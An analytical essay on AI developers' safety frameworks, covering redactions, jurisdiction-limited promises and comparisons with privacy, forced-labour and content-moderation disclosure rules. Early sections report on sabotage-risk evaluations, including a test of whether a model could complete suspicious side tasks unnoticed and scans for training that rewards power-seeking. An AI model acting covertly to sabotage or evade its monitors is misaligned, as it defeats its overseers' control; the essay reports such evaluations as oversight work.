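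Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 might use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions there. Anthropic removed some text because publishing it would make misuse more likely, and some because it was commercially sensitive and the public would gain too little from reading it. Unlike the clause in California's SB 53, this commercial test covers information that may not be a trade secret, but it also weighs the benefit to the public, which SB 53's clause does not explicitly do.

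METR received the full text of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR counted five redactions, each with a footnote. It looked at their scope, the reasons given, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the redacted text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had labelled four of the cuts as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth as protecting public safety, and METR would have added operational security. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without helping the public much to understand the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little harm.

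These cuts were in a voluntary report, and the practice is older than SB 53's duty to explain redactions. Anthropic's *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) gave the same two kinds of reason for its redactions, and METR also read the unredacted text of that report. A footnoted redaction in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that Californian law changed how the company writes.

Some redaction marks give the reader very little information. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, shows one entry only as "[Appendix redacted]". It comes between an appendix on levels of protection and one on the security of model weights, so a reader might guess that it covers security. SB 53's duty to describe and justify redactions may not apply here, since Anthropic addresses many of its legal duties in separate documents.

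In the next report, from August, Anthropic redacted an entire incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company had asked its Mythos 5 model to review a draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model's review rated the redacted incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. This is weak evidence that the redaction was wrong, because the reviewer was one of the company's own models and took 24 minutes. But Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, so outsiders at least know to ask about the redaction.

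Outside evaluators also redact their own reports. Sato, commenting on METR's public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, wrote that METR had redacted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that this kind of review was reasonable for a public document not meant as formal oversight.

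Nothing suggests Anthropic or METR posted a fuller copy for one country than for another. METR's reviewers and Anthropic's technical staff saw more of the Opus 4.6 report than the public did because of their work, not where they lived.

### Omissions that leave no mark

METR's review also shows how much a report can leave out without any visible redactions. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers changed METR's assessment. METR had been concerned about whether Anthropic's training rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for such incentives, and after it sent METR more information about the results, METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the environments.

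Anthropic also told METR about problems with a test of how well Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model had probably done worse on the test than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes.

METR says the redacted passages did not greatly influence its conclusions. It did not review whether Anthropic should have included the other information that Anthropic shared with it privately. Someone who checked only the five marked redactions in this report would therefore have missed material that mattered to an expert reader. People outside METR know about the failed scans only because METR itself published the figure.

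A redaction rule can't make a company mark an omission it doesn't know about. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on conversations that passed through its human feedback platforms, where contractors help to train and test models. The Next Web puts the total at around 133 million exchanges, involving roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic's February report left this out because the company had not considered those platforms a source of risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the gap as one that Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier. In August, Anthropic revised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

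Summaries and vague drafting are more deliberate. OpenAI's public framework doubles as its European summary, and its readers can't see where the longer version held by the AI Office contains more. A developer can also write that it applies "appropriate filters" to biology requests instead of stating how many requests the filters miss. SB 53's duty to describe and justify redactions doesn't cover a figure that was never in the document.

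Companies therefore have a slightly perverse incentive to write a vague sentence instead of openly redacting a specific one, because a redaction attracts attention and requires a reason. Of the current laws, New York's addresses this best. It requires frameworks to be written "in detail", so an official could object to a sentence for being vague. In California, the official would have to argue that the sentence failed to describe the company's approach at all.

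### Can one regulator show another what it has?

The gap between regulators would shrink if they could exchange files. California's law does little to encourage such exchanges across borders. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The clause doesn't include foreign governments among the recipients or cover summaries of risk from internal use. Before sending anything, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has a similar list for incident reports.

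New York gives its officials more freedom. Its office may pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, considering factors such as the severity of an incident and the need to coordinate. That phrase doesn't clearly exclude a regulator in London or Tokyo. But the legislators may have been thinking only of American agencies, and nobody has tested the point because the law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

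In Europe, the Code places filings under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act. These rules allow the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection. Californian officials would therefore probably need an agreement with the EU before they could read the European version of a framework.

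A foreign government that wants the full text may find it quicker to ask the developer. The American state laws restrict what officials do with filings, but they don't stop a company from showing the full text to someone else, as Anthropic did with METR. The government would then depend on the company's goodwill and have no legal right to the next version.

All three states also exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. Illinois extends the exemption to auditors' notes and working papers that reach the state. Without these exemptions, a single successful records request could put a filing online, where anyone in the world could read it. New York's exemption also covers reports that its office has sent to another government body, but a foreign regulator that received one would have to follow its own country's disclosure rules.

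### Security and the problem of checking

California's legislature said these filings should be secret because disclosing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Developers give much the same reason for redacting their public reports. If a company published the exact kinds of biology questions its filter misses, an attacker would know which questions to try.

Non-divisibility makes this argument stronger. If a government publishes the details so that its own scientists can read them, everyone else can read them too, including people it would never trust with them. The more widely a document circulates, the more reason its author has to leave out dangerous detail, so some of the most useful information about safeguards is also the least suitable for a public framework.

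Outsiders can't check a redaction they don't know about. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's August report a moderately positive sign overall, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". He thinks the company volunteered a lot of alarming information it could have withheld, which is some reason to trust it about the rest. But a company could also disclose several moderate failures and hide a serious one, and readers couldn't tell from the document.

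An independent reviewer can solve part of the problem by reading the full text and publishing a judgement on the cuts. METR did this for the Opus 4.6 report, but only because Anthropic invited it to. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, though The Next Web found that it had not yet done so. Illinois will make outside review compulsory in 2028. Auditors there will have to assess compliance with the publication rules, including the limits on redaction, so they should be able to object when a company cuts more than it needs to. A reader in Nairobi still won't see the redacted passages, but will be able to read the published part of the auditor's opinion on the same day as a reader in Chicago.

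## Can annexes and scope clauses confine a promise to one jurisdiction?

A scope clause limits what a text covers but, unlike a redaction, leaves the whole text online. If a company writes "We will retest any model we sell in the EU", someone in Nairobi can read the promise, but it doesn't apply to a model the company sells only in Kenya.

A developer can write a jurisdictional limit into its framework by putting a promise in an annex for one law, restricting it to the models that law covers, or naming the subsidiary that has to keep it. It can also follow one law's timetable for updates or take a definition from one statute. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has examples of all of these except the annex. Some of these limits could leave people outside Europe less protected, while others only affect where a form is sent.

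### Updates for models under the AI Act

OpenAI's most important limit is on its promise to update the Model Reports that the European Code requires. The promise covers only models "subject to the EU AI Act". For those models, OpenAI promises to update a report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. This might happen, for example, because further training changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations raise the risk, or a serious incident occurs. OpenAI would complete a new risk assessment before updating the report.

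The clause distinguishes between models rather than users, so if OpenAI sells the same model in France and Canada, the European promise leads to a new assessment whose results hold in both countries.

Canadians benefit only if OpenAI acts on the result everywhere. OpenAI's general rule against deploying a model with too much remaining risk gives some reason to expect that, but it covers release decisions and doesn't clearly require OpenAI to withdraw a model already in use.

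The limit would matter most for a model that OpenAI did not offer in Europe. If the company released a model in the United States several months before Europe, a serious incident in Ohio during that gap might not trigger the promise. GovAI found no such delays among public releases in early 2026, so these cases may be rare. They could become more common if companies keep giving their most dangerous models only to selected partners, because it is debatable when the AI Act covers such models.

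People outside the EU might also never hear about a new assessment. The updated report goes to the AI Office, and the Code doesn't always require a public summary. OpenAI says it publishes details in system cards when a model launches, but it doesn't promise to revise the card whenever it updates the report.

The framework's next promise is harder to assign to one jurisdiction because it does not mention the AI Act. Every six months, OpenAI will decide whether to update the reports on its "most capable frontier models". It can skip an update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under an appendix to the Code. The reference to the Code suggests that OpenAI was thinking of Europe. A Californian official could still reasonably read the promise as covering every frontier model,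 because it does not repeat the limit in the framework's previous paragraph.

OpenAI also says that it "may" run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the model's risks have changed. This option covers any model in the framework, wherever OpenAI sells it, whereas OpenAI's firmest wording on the subject has the narrowest geographic scope.

### Two OpenAI companies for two laws

OpenAI divides legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 "for covered models in the United States". OpenAI Ireland Limited provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes".

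The Code gives OpenAI a reason to name the Irish board. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer has to allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in its framework. Naming the Irish board covers risk oversight and gives the Commission a company inside the EU that it can question.

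This division probably changes little about how OpenAI builds or tests a model, because the framework describes one set of tests, one incident plan and one Safety Advisory Group for both companies. The Irish board might object to a European release that the American company had approved. If it blocked the release, Europeans would avoid a risk that Canadians faced, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the board can do that.

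The framework names no company responsible for Brazil, so a Brazilian user can't tell from the text which company to complain to if something goes wrong. She may still benefit from the procedures that both companies maintain, which are meant to ensure that OpenAI follows the framework.

OpenAI's phrase "in the United States" may also be narrower than the law it describes. SB 53's definition of "deploy", as Counsel Stack reproduces it, includes no location requirement for the third party receiving a model. OpenAI's wording doesn't change what the statute covers, so California could argue that OpenAI needs a transparency report for a model it releases only in Canada. OpenAI might reply that a state has no authority to regulate a Canadian release.

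A clause that limits which models a promise covers also does not settle which governments can enforce it. OpenAI put its European promises in the framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow. If OpenAI failed to update the report on a model it sells in France, the AI Office could ask why, but California might also allege a breach.

OpenAI could answer that the Irish company made the promise, and that SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk as California defines it. The second answer is strong if the missing update concerned election interference, which California's definition leaves out, but much weaker if the update concerned biological weapons.

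### Repairs, deadlines and incident reports

OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year. It promises to draft and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the European Code or needs new measures to keep following it. It makes no matching promise for SB 53.

How much this matters abroad depends on what went wrong. If OpenAI had given outside testers too little time with a model before releasing it, the obvious fix would be to give them longer next time, which would benefit everyone who used the next model. If it had sent a report to the AI Office three days late, the fix would matter only to the AI Office. SB 53 already makes it unlawful for OpenAI to ignore its framework, which makes the absence of a Californian plan less serious. But Californians still have no public promise that OpenAI will fix the cause of a failure as well as answer for it.

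The timetable for the yearly review also depends on the jurisdiction. OpenAI counts the 12 months from the dates on which SB 53 and the Code took effect, which are about five months apart. It could hold two reviews, but one each summer would meet both deadlines and cost less. The timetable affects when OpenAI looks for problems, so a difference of a few months should have little effect on users anywhere.

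Incident reports are local too, but a regulator's follow-up questions may have effects elsewhere. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If either company corrected a model as a result, customers outside Europe would probably benefit.

### Definitions borrowed from a statute

A legal definition can widen a promise as well as narrow it. OpenAI's framework covers both frontier models as defined by California's SB 53 and models that the EU AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. The EU's computing threshold is lower, so the framework includes models that SB 53 would leave out. A reader in Ohio therefore gets OpenAI's general promises about testing and safeguards for those models too.

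The drawback is that the promise changes when the law does. If both California and the EU later raised their computing thresholds, OpenAI's framework would cover fewer models worldwide, even if OpenAI left the text unchanged. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework avoids this because it doesn't depend on legal thresholds.

xAI has moved from one jurisdiction's vocabulary to another's. In its December 2025 framework, xAI quoted California's definition of catastrophic risk in full, but added that the risks it managed were "not limited to" that definition. In the June 2026 edition, xAI no longer mentions California's law. It follows the European Code's four risks, including harmful manipulation, and credits the Code in footnotes.

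The June edition does not restrict those European categories to Europe. xAI applies them to its frontier models in general, so its promise about manipulation covers users of its chatbot Grok in India as well as in Italy. This is a fairly clear case of European wording reaching users outside Europe through a company's own document.

The wider promise is also harder to check. In December, xAI said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. These limits were not demanding, especially the second, but an outsider could have checked a test result against them. The June edition has neither number. xAI doesn't explain why, and the change of vocabulary may not be the cause.

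### The closest thing to an annex

The December document also ended with something close to an annex, a disclosure about training data that xAI added under AB 2013, another Californian law. In it, xAI says that it trained its models on trillions to tens of trillions of tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text), used user data for every model except Grok 1, and began training Grok 4 in about September 2024.

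xAI wrote this disclosure for California, but the facts in it are true everywhere. A researcher in Berlin who wants to know whether xAI trains on users' data learns as much from it as a researcher in Sacramento. A local annex can confine a promise, such as human review of complaints from Californian customers, but it can't confine a fact about a model.

The OpenAI, Google and Meta frameworks have no annex for a single country or state. Anthropic's separate compliance framework does some of what such an annex would do, on a larger scale, but it is a supplement for regulation in general, not just for California.

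### Other developers rarely limit promises by place

Several companies promise to reassess a model's risks when circumstances change. Of the companies compared below, only OpenAI limits that promise to one jurisdiction, in its European clauses.

| Developer | What leads to a new assessment or report | Models covered | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | The basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds | Models subject to the EU AI Act | "Will" update the report as appropriate |
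| **xAI** | Yearly assessment; also an updated model, a serious incident, riskier uses, or a change in the basis for accepting risk | Frontier models generally | "Will" do the yearly assessment; "may" do smaller ones at other times |
| **Google** | A later version has new abilities that could undermine the case for accepting its risks | Later versions released outside Google | Google decides whether it needs a full new assessment |
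| **Meta** | A change that materially alters the earlier assessment, such as a major incident or an open release | Frontier models with a published report | "Will" update the report promptly |

Whether a company signed the European Code is a poor guide to how widely its promises apply. Meta refused to sign, yet it made the broadest firm promise in the table. OpenAI signed but restricted a similar promise to models under European law. Meta also says it will publish the original report, so outsiders can compare it with a later version.

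Some of Meta's wording resembles the Code's. The Code requires companies to give the people responsible for risk enough human, financial and computational resources, and access to information. Meta says its Chief AI Officer will ensure that the Director of Alignment and Risk has sufficient "human, financial, and computational resources". Meta may have taken the idea from elsewhere, but the match suggests that a company can borrow from the Code without accepting it.

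No commitment in Google's framework is limited to one jurisdiction. Google DeepMind reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that the company is following it. Each review checks the company's adherence to the whole framework. OpenAI promises a repair plan, but only for the European Code. Google promises less after a review, saying only that it "may" update its approach.

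A company has less reason to put scope clauses in a model card. The card mainly reports the results of the company's tests on a model, and those results apply in every country if customers everywhere use the same model. A scope clause would be useful mainly where the safeguards differ by country.

### Signing one chapter of the Code, or none

Before it writes a framework, a company can limit its commitments by choosing how much of the European Code to sign. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. It listed xAI for the safety and security chapter only, and did not list Meta or the leading Chinese developers.

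Meta and xAI, the two American holdouts, have hardly changed their positions since the Code appeared in July 2025. Meta objected that the Code restricts innovation and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). xAI criticised the parts it declined to sign as "overreach", according to TechInformed. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The Commission's list of signatories is slightly shorter than the 26 or so companies that Euronews counted in August 2025, and the Commission does not explain the difference.

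A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must still comply with the AI Act. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's* (2025) reports that a company that declines loses the legal certainty that signatories get. xAI loses it for transparency and copyright. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the transparency chapter requires signatories to keep detailed records on nearly every general-purpose model they distribute in the EU. xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency requirements.

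Meta has to do this for safety as well. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies outside the Code must report their measures to the AI Office and show how those measures satisfy the Act. One way is a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's, so a company that rejected the Code can still be assessed against it.

The Commission also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models for testing. A company that refuses to sign may therefore promise less in public but have to tell the regulator more in private. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. If Meta has supplied a gap analysis, readers in other countries have no right under the Code to see it.

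Small developers can sign selectively in a more exact way. A company that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk can still volunteer for the safety chapter, and the Commission expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will cover. That specification works like a scope clause in the signature.

Signing the Code's safety chapter seems to affect the frameworks companies publish for all jurisdictions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed it and now address harmful manipulation in a public framework, while Meta has done neither. Five companies are too few to prove much, and xAI added the subject almost a year after announcing that it would sign. But it did so about a month before enforcement began, which fits the idea that the Code was the reason.

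Signing a code in one jurisdiction can also change a company's conduct worldwide. In August 2026, Anthropic signed a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that the company then began adding machine-readable marks to Claude's text and images for users everywhere. Anthropic made the commitment under European rules and could in principle have marked only European users' output, so the worldwide change is better evidence that local commitments spread in practice than a shared paragraph in a framework is.

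### When a local limit is worth having

Scope clauses make a document more accurate. The AI Act applies to some of OpenAI's models and may not apply to others. If OpenAI promised to follow every European procedure for every model, it would have to do work that no law required or risk breaking its word. It might make the promises vague instead, which would be worse for readers in Europe and wouldn't help anyone else.

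A clause or annex can also spare readers irrelevant detail. Someone in Sacramento who wants to know how OpenAI tests for biological risk doesn't need the AI Office's filing deadlines. People in other countries lose almost nothing when a deadline, a contact address or the name of a subsidiary is limited to one jurisdiction.

Limiting a promise to one jurisdiction does more harm when the promise concerns safety work. A Brazilian hospital that uses an OpenAI model has to work out whether the model is subject to a European law before it knows whether OpenAI has promised to reassess the model after a serious incident. If companies added many such clauses, their frameworks would still look the same in every country, but customers and journalists outside the favoured markets could hold the companies to much less. That would disappoint some supporters of the Code. A statement issued with the final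 text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, described the safety chapter as a possible "starting point for global standards", even though the underlying duties apply to models on the EU market.

OpenAI could promise to reassess any frontier model when its basis for accepting the risk no longer holds, and separately promise to send the AI Office an updated Model Report if the model is subject to the AI Act. The wording would remain legally accurate, and the change would add little work because most of OpenAI's public models probably reach Europe anyway. Meta already makes the first promise for the models it reports on.

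## Did earlier online disclosure rules spread across borders?

The best evidence comes from privacy policies, and it counts against the idea that publishing a promise extends it to readers in other countries. In May 2018, the EU's GDPR gave people stronger rights over their personal data and required companies to explain those rights. Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019 to see whether American companies gave Americans the same rights. Many companies' publicly available policies reserved those rights for Europeans.

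### Rights for Europeans only

The sample consisted of 357 popular US sites and 336 sites aimed at people in Germany or the UK, which was then in the EU. Frankenreiter compared weekly copies of each site's policy where he could get them, and made sure the copies from US sites were the ones Americans saw. The GDPR generally didn't cover an American company's dealings with American customers, so any new rights for those customers would be a sign of de facto spread.

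Between April and July 2018, half of the US sites added new text that made up at least a tenth of their policy. Only 20 had done so between the previous November and February. But a count of new words can't show who benefits from them, because a new paragraph may limit the right it describes to Europeans.

Frankenreiter therefore examined the policies of 246 randomly chosen sites more closely, 150 of them American. Coders checked the versions in force on 2 April and 1 October 2018 for nine things that the GDPR requires. Seven were customers' rights, such as the right to have data erased, and two concerned the legal basis for collecting data. The coders recorded whether a site offered each item to everyone, to nobody or only to Europeans. Each US site thus received one score out of nine for its European customers and another for its American ones.

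By October, the US sites gave Europeans an average of 2.98 of the nine items and Americans 1.23. Fifty-two of the 150 US sites gave Europeans more than half of the items, but only ten gave Americans that many. The EU sites' average rose from 1.57 in April to 6.13, so the coding did detect the law's effect where it applied.

Of the 150 US sites, 58 (39 per cent) treated Europeans better. Such sites were a majority only among those that had strengthened their policies, although the article's abstract describes most US services as treating the two groups differently. The other 92 sites treated everyone alike, and most of them offered little to anyone. On these figures, at least 82 of them met no more than four of the nine requirements for any customer.

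Companies divided their promises in several ways. Amazon rewrote the policy on its European sites three days before the GDPR took effect but did not change the American one. Pinterest used a single policy, which listed rights such as data deletion after the words "If you're an EEA user" (the European Economic Area is the EU and three neighbouring countries). OpenAI's promise about models "subject to the EU AI Act" is similar, but it depends on the model rather than where the user lives.

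A company can also withdraw a promise it has extended to everyone. In April 2018 Airbnb told American users that they could ask it to erase their personal information. In January 2019 it changed the sentence to say that people could request this "in certain jurisdictions".

Privacy policies are only a proxy for what companies do with data. All the privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed dismissed the idea that companies quietly extended Europeans' special rights to other customers. Companies can also fall short of their worldwide promises. Facebook said in 2018 that it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on, but it was on by default for many American users. This was part of the alleged misconduct behind Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019.

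### Why the largest companies were exceptions

Google and Facebook, the usual examples of European privacy law spreading across borders, each adopted essentially one policy for everyone. Four of the five biggest online companies did the same. If the cost of running two systems explained this, smaller sites should have been more likely to choose a single policy.

Frankenreiter found the opposite among the 70 US sites that had strengthened their policies. In his model, an online shop with 22 million visitors a month had a 23.5 per cent chance of offering everyone the same terms, and one with 113 million had a 40.2 per cent chance. The share of visitors from the EU made no clear difference. For a dating or adult site with 22 million visitors, the chance was about 81 per cent. Seventy sites are too few for these percentages to be precise, but the pattern fits an explanation based on reputation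 better than one based on cost, since people choosing a dating site have obvious reasons to care about privacy.

The largest companies may also have wanted to persuade American politicians that they didn't need a new privacy law. In a summary of the study for ProMarket, Frankenreiter notes that Facebook announced its global policy during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when its handling of personal data was under intense scrutiny. A company that makes a promise for that reason could drop it once the pressure eases.

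The study could also have missed changes that never appeared in a privacy policy. Frankenreiter cites research by Peukert and colleagues, who found that websites cut their use of outside services after the GDPR took effect, even where the law didn't apply. A company can handle deletion requests one customer at a time, but if it removes an outside service from its website, the change may reach every visitor. However, Dabrowski and colleagues found that many sites used cookies differently for visitors inside and outside the EU, so website features can also vary by place.

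### One forced-labour statement for several countries

Company statements on forced labour are closer to safety frameworks, because they describe how a whole business manages a risk. In 2010, California passed an early law requiring them, and the UK, Australia and Canada later passed similar ones. This order is consistent with de jure spread, though the dates alone don't show that one government copied another.

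Official guidance now supports using one statement for three of these countries. Public Safety Canada's *International Reporting on Modern Slavery, Forced Labour and Child Labour* (2025) is an optional template that Canada developed with the UK and Australia. It groups their requirements under seven headings, including supply chains, policies, risk assessments and staff training, but doesn't cover California. Canada accepts a report written for another country if it covers the right period and everything Canadian law requires.

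A company can use a single statement because the facts are much the same wherever it reports them. If a clothing company buys cotton from one supplier and sells the shirts in London, Sydney and Toronto, it can describe that supplier once. The local additions mostly concern who approves the statement and where it goes.

| Country | Which companies | What stays local |
|---|---|---|
| **UK** | Turnover of at least £36 million | Approval by the board and a director's signature; statement on the company's website, with a link from the homepage |
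| **Australia** | Revenue of at least A$100 million | Approval by the main governing body and a signature; filing with the government within six months of the end of the reporting period |
| **Canada** | Companies listed in Canada, or with business or assets there, that meet certain size tests | Signed attestation of approval; online questionnaire and PDF by 31 May; report on the company's website |

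Some differences in content remain. Only Canada asks what a company has done for vulnerable families who lose income when it stops using forced or child labour. Australia requires a company to describe how it consulted the businesses it owns or controls. British law lists topics that a statement "may" include, whereas the topics listed in Australian law are mandatory. A company that covers all of these topics in one document gives British readers information that British law doesn't require, so the disclosure spreads even if the company's conduct stays the same.

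It is unclear how often companies use one text for several governments. Wray reports in *One template, three jurisdictions* that 5,795 organisations filed under the Canadian law in 2024, its first year, and that 13.7 per cent of them also had to report under at least one other country's law. About 790 organisations might therefore have reused a text, but the figure doesn't show how many did.

A shared statement can also be weak. The template encourages companies to admit what they don't know, for example that they have traced their direct suppliers but not the farms or mines further back. That admission is useful to readers anywhere, but a company could repeat it every year without tracing a single farm, and SB 53 leaves frontier developers similar freedom.

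### Do Digital Services Act reports count only Europeans?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish figures on how they moderate content. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must do so twice a year. Since July 2025 they have had to collect the figures to fit a common template, and they published the first reports in that format in February 2026.

Some of the figures cover only the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets out the template, requires companies to list government orders by the member state that issued them. The largest platforms must also give their number of users in each member state. A reader in Brazil can open the file and see how many orders a platform received from Austria, but not how many it received from Brazil.

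The scope is less clear for posts that a platform removes on its own initiative. Platforms report the total number of such measures in the template, which has no column for country. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) examined 439 million moderation decisions and found that platforms applied the vast majority uniformly across the EU and its EEA neighbours. This shows that platforms rarely treated countries such as France and Spain differently, but not whether they also removed the same posts in countries outside the EEA, such as Brazil.

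Earlier online disclosure rules may often have spread across borders. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) studied the first harmonised reports from eight large platforms, alongside a public EU database in which platforms record individual decisions. For Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and TikTok, more than 99 per cent of the database entries were actions that the platform took on its own initiative under its terms and conditions. If those terms are the same worldwide, a post removed for breaking them in Madrid is probably removed in São Paulo too, even if the published count covers only Europe.

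Even so, a foreign reader wouldn't learn much from the report about moderation in their own country. According to Social Media Today, TikTok's report for the first half of 2026 gives about 104 million removals. The site puts TikTok's audience at 189 million people in the EU and 200 million in the United States. An American can't work out from these figures how many American posts TikTok removed.

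How a company breaks down its figures can matter more to foreign readers than where it publishes them. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official EU language. Facebook and Instagram reported it for all 24 languages, including Portuguese, so their figures may give some idea of how well the same tools work in Brazil. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead. A figure for Portugal is less useful to a Brazilian, because it may mix several languages and depends on what people in Portugal post.

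A common template hasn't made the reports reliable. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other measures under its own terms, excluding those on advertisements, while the EU database listed about 170,000. X reported more than 388,000 actions in response to notices of illegal content, but the database listed none. The researchers suspect that separate teams at X handle the two kinds of report. YouTube also claimed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

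These mismatches arose within one company, under one law and for the same six months. An AI developer that has to report an incident to California, New York and the EU, each with its own form and deadline, could easily give inconsistent accounts. Outsiders could detect the mismatch at YouTube because both sets of figures were public, but AI incident reports are confidential.

### Where AI safety documents fit

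The three precedents differ mainly in what they describe. A company-wide practice is the same in every country, but a company can vary its treatment of individual users, and an account of local events may be accurate without covering events elsewhere. Most documents contain some of all three kinds of information.

| Disclosure | Company-wide practice | Treatment of individual users | Local events |
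|---|---|---|---|
| **Privacy policy** | Some: how the company stores and shares data | Most: rights to see, correct or delete data | Little |
| **Forced-labour statement** | Most: suppliers, policies, training | Little | Some: cases found at particular suppliers |
| **Digital Services Act report** | Some: moderation tools and staff | Some: removals and suspended accounts | Most: users and government orders in each country |
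| **Safety framework** | Most: thresholds, tests, security of model weights | Some: filters and limits on access | Little |
| **Model card** | Most: test results for one model | Some: safeguards that may vary by user | Little |
| **Incident report** | Some: a fault in the model or its safeguards | Some: misuse by a particular customer | Most: what happened, where and when |

Safety frameworks are closest to forced-labour statements. A developer's account of how it protects its model weights is like a retailer's account of how it checks its suppliers, because a company can use either for several governments with few changes. The sections on filters and access are more like a privacy policy. A developer could offer human review of accounts suspended for suspicious biology questions only to customers in the EU, much as Pinterest limited its right of deletion.

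Frameworks also resemble privacy policies in that both describe future conduct. A forced-labour statement covers the company's previous financial year, and a company can't confine what has already happened to one market. In a framework, the developer promises what it will do. Because SB 53 makes those promises binding, the developer has a reason to limit them that a company describing last year's audits doesn't have.

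Model cards are harder to split by jurisdiction, since they mostly report past tests of a model that customers everywhere use. A card can still be more useful to some readers than others. For instance, if the developer tested its filters only in English, a Kenyan official would learn little from the results about how the filters handle requests in Swahili.

Incident reports resemble the most local parts of a Digital Services Act report. Because the American states will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, a foreign reader may learn less about an AI incident in California than about a government order that TikTok received in Austria. However, if an incident exposes a fault in the model itself, the developer might describe the fault in its next model card, which people in every country could read.

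### Where the comparison fails

Frankenreiter studied hundreds of websites, while METR found only twelve companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025. An average across many websites is a poor guide to what a dozen companies will do, especially when the largest websites behaved differently from the rest. Two of those exceptions were Google and Facebook, and both Google and Facebook's owner, Meta, are frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are also under close public scrutiny. In this respect, the study gives more reason to expect frameworks to spread than its headline result suggests.

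A website owner who refuses to delete an American's data can keep using it, and so benefits from treating Americans differently from Europeans. A developer that sells one model everywhere has no similar reason to act on a test result only in Europe. The decline in websites' use of outside services is therefore a better precedent for testing and training than the right of deletion, which is the better comparison for filters that cost money with every request.

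Forced-labour statements are a loose match for frontier AI safety frameworks, because a clothing company depends on what its suppliers tell it and may never have visited the farm that grows its cotton. A frontier developer runs its own tests and guards its own model weights, so it can describe both in much more detail and has less excuse for being vague. Even so, outsiders may find a detailed safety framework harder to check than a vague statement about cotton, because they can sometimes visit a farm or interview its workers but usually can't inspect a developer's unreleased models.

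Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a change by one company also matters more. When Airbnb narrowed its promise to erase data, hundreds of other websites in the sample kept their existing policies. If one leading AI developer limited its main safety promises to Europe, people elsewhere would lose those promises for some of the world's most capable models, and its few competitors would have a precedent for doing the same.

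## What can other governments do with a framework published for someone else's law?

A government with no frontier AI law of its own can still use the frameworks that developers publish for California and Europe. It can treat a framework as evidence of what a company promised, accept it in place of a local filing, copy the law behind it, or rely on it without legislating. Copying the law gives a government the most control, because it can then punish a company that breaks its framework. Relying on another government's law takes almost no resources, but that government can change the law without consulting other countries.

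### Who can punish a broken promise?

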